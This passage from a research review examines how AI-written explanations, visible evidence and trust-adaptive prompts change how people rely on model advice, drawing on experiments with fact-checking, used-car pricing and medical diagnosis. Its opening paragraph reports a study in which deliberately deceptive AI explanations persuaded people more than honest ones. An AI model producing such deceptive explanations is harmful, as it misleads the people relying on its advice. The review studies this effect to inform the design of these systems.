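Someone who wants to mislead people can exploit the same tendency. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people made 20 judgements each. False classifications persuaded them more when accompanied by an AI-written explanation, and deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones. The empty explanations in the nutrition app also raised trust, but they contained nothing false. The deceptive explanations may have been more persuasive than the honest ones because they could include any claim that supported the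 conclusion, true or not. They were deliberately deceptive, so the result describes misuse rather than an adviser's ordinary mistakes.

### Evidence on the same screen

If people rarely click on links, designers can put the evidence next to the advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims from professional fact-checkers, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from 2024. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could click to open two pieces of evidence on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty as a percentage. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

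About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than clicked on links in Kim's experiment. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of the group without explanations opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The rate for wrong verdicts was 39% with explanations of the verdict, 32% with explanations of the certainty and 36% with neither, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That fits the results, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence protected them. Choosing more research is also easier than finding an error, and participants chose it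 for about a quarter of the right verdicts too.

People who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more often (r = .26), and people who trusted it less said they used the evidence more often (r = −.29). Participants rated their trust at the end, and these ratings do not measure how often they followed the advice. Distrust may have led people to check the evidence, as one participant described ("I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed"), or they may have lost trust because the evidence contradicted the verdict.

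The paper probably contains an error about trust. It reports that people with more trust used the verdicts more often overall, but also that this correlation was negative in all three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Groups with such similar averages could hardly produce both results. The three negative correlations average −.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of evidence, so they probably describe the use of evidence instead.

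### Photographs, specifications and a fused verdict

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used GPT-5.1, the most recent model in these experiments, which OpenAI released in late 2025. The model judged whether each used car was overpriced three times, once from photographs, once from technical details such as mileage, and once from both. Participants received the judgment based on both as advice. The 240 participants, who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not dealers, each judged 16 cars. They saw either the advice alone or the advice with the two separate judgments, with or without written explanations.

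Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). The result is significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test (p = .025), which checks only for an improvement. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice about as often either way (2.3 percentage points less with explanations).

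The advice was right for 75% of the cars, so following it more often was bound to help on average. Weighting the changes by how often the advice was right or wrong gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 more correct decisions in 100. People could have gained this without getting better at recognising errors. Even the most accurate group, which had both explanations and separate verdicts, was right only 66.9% of the time and would have reached 75% by following all the advice.

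The separate verdicts lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040). The drop came from cars whose photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. For these cars, people overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice when they could see that the verdicts agreed and 37.5% when they couldn't. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistake.

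Visible disagreement made no difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (46.7% of the time with it and 46.2% without it). This seems compatible with the evidence that contradictions help, because some contradictions are easier to resolve than others. A reader who notices that 213 million isn't two thirds of 430 million knows that the answer is wrong, but one who learns that the photographs suggest a fair price and the specifications don't still has to work out which is right. The researchers had also chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so people were right to ignore disagreement as a sign of error.

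### Explaining only when trust is low

*Adjust for Trust* tested the idea of giving supporting explanations only when trust is low. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the system's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

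Most of the advice came from a simulated system, with explanations written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was below 5, the adaptive version added an explanation supporting the advice, which made people reject correct advice less often. In a separate test, it added reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8, which made people accept wrong advice less often. Showing supporting explanations every time helped less and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

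A smaller test used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group. The figures cover only problems on which the person and the model disagreed at first:

| Result | No added text | Text adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
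| Correct final answers, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are large, but timing may not fully explain them. People who saw explanations only at moments of low trust also saw fewer of them, and may have read them more carefully because they were unusual. A comparison group that saw equally few explanations at random moments would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of rarity. The software also made people wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before they could answer. In another test, a 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

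The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few people would do for long. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the interactions instead, their best estimate correlated at only .51 with the ratings, and none of the estimates was good at identifying moments of low or high trust. Low trust can also be justified. If a system is bad at a certain kind of problem and its user has noticed, a persuasive explanation will make the user's decisions worse.

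### What newer models may change

A more accurate model changes the balance between explanations and sources. Let p be the share of claims that the model judges correctly. With the accuracies that Si's team measured, people would be right in these shares of cases:

Explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

Wikipedia paragraphs: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

The two accuracies are equal when p is 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. GPT-3.5-turbo was just above that level, at 78%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the formulas give 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, so explanations would save time and lead to better decisions on average. People would still do worse than the model alone and miss most of its errors. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a better model in the same way, but they would probably follow it more often.

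Better models may also make errors harder to spot. Many of the people who caught ChatGPT's mistakes in 2023 did so because the text contradicted itself, but a newer model may write a wrong explanation that is consistent. Sources can help people catch errors even then, provided that the sources are real and people read them.

The car experiment suggests that people respond to explanations from a 2025 model much as they did to earlier ones, by following the advice somewhat more without noticing more errors. The researchers chose the cars so that a quarter of the advice would be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model is wrong in ordinary use. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, people may stop checking altogether, and an experiment with 16 decisions per person is too short to reveal that.
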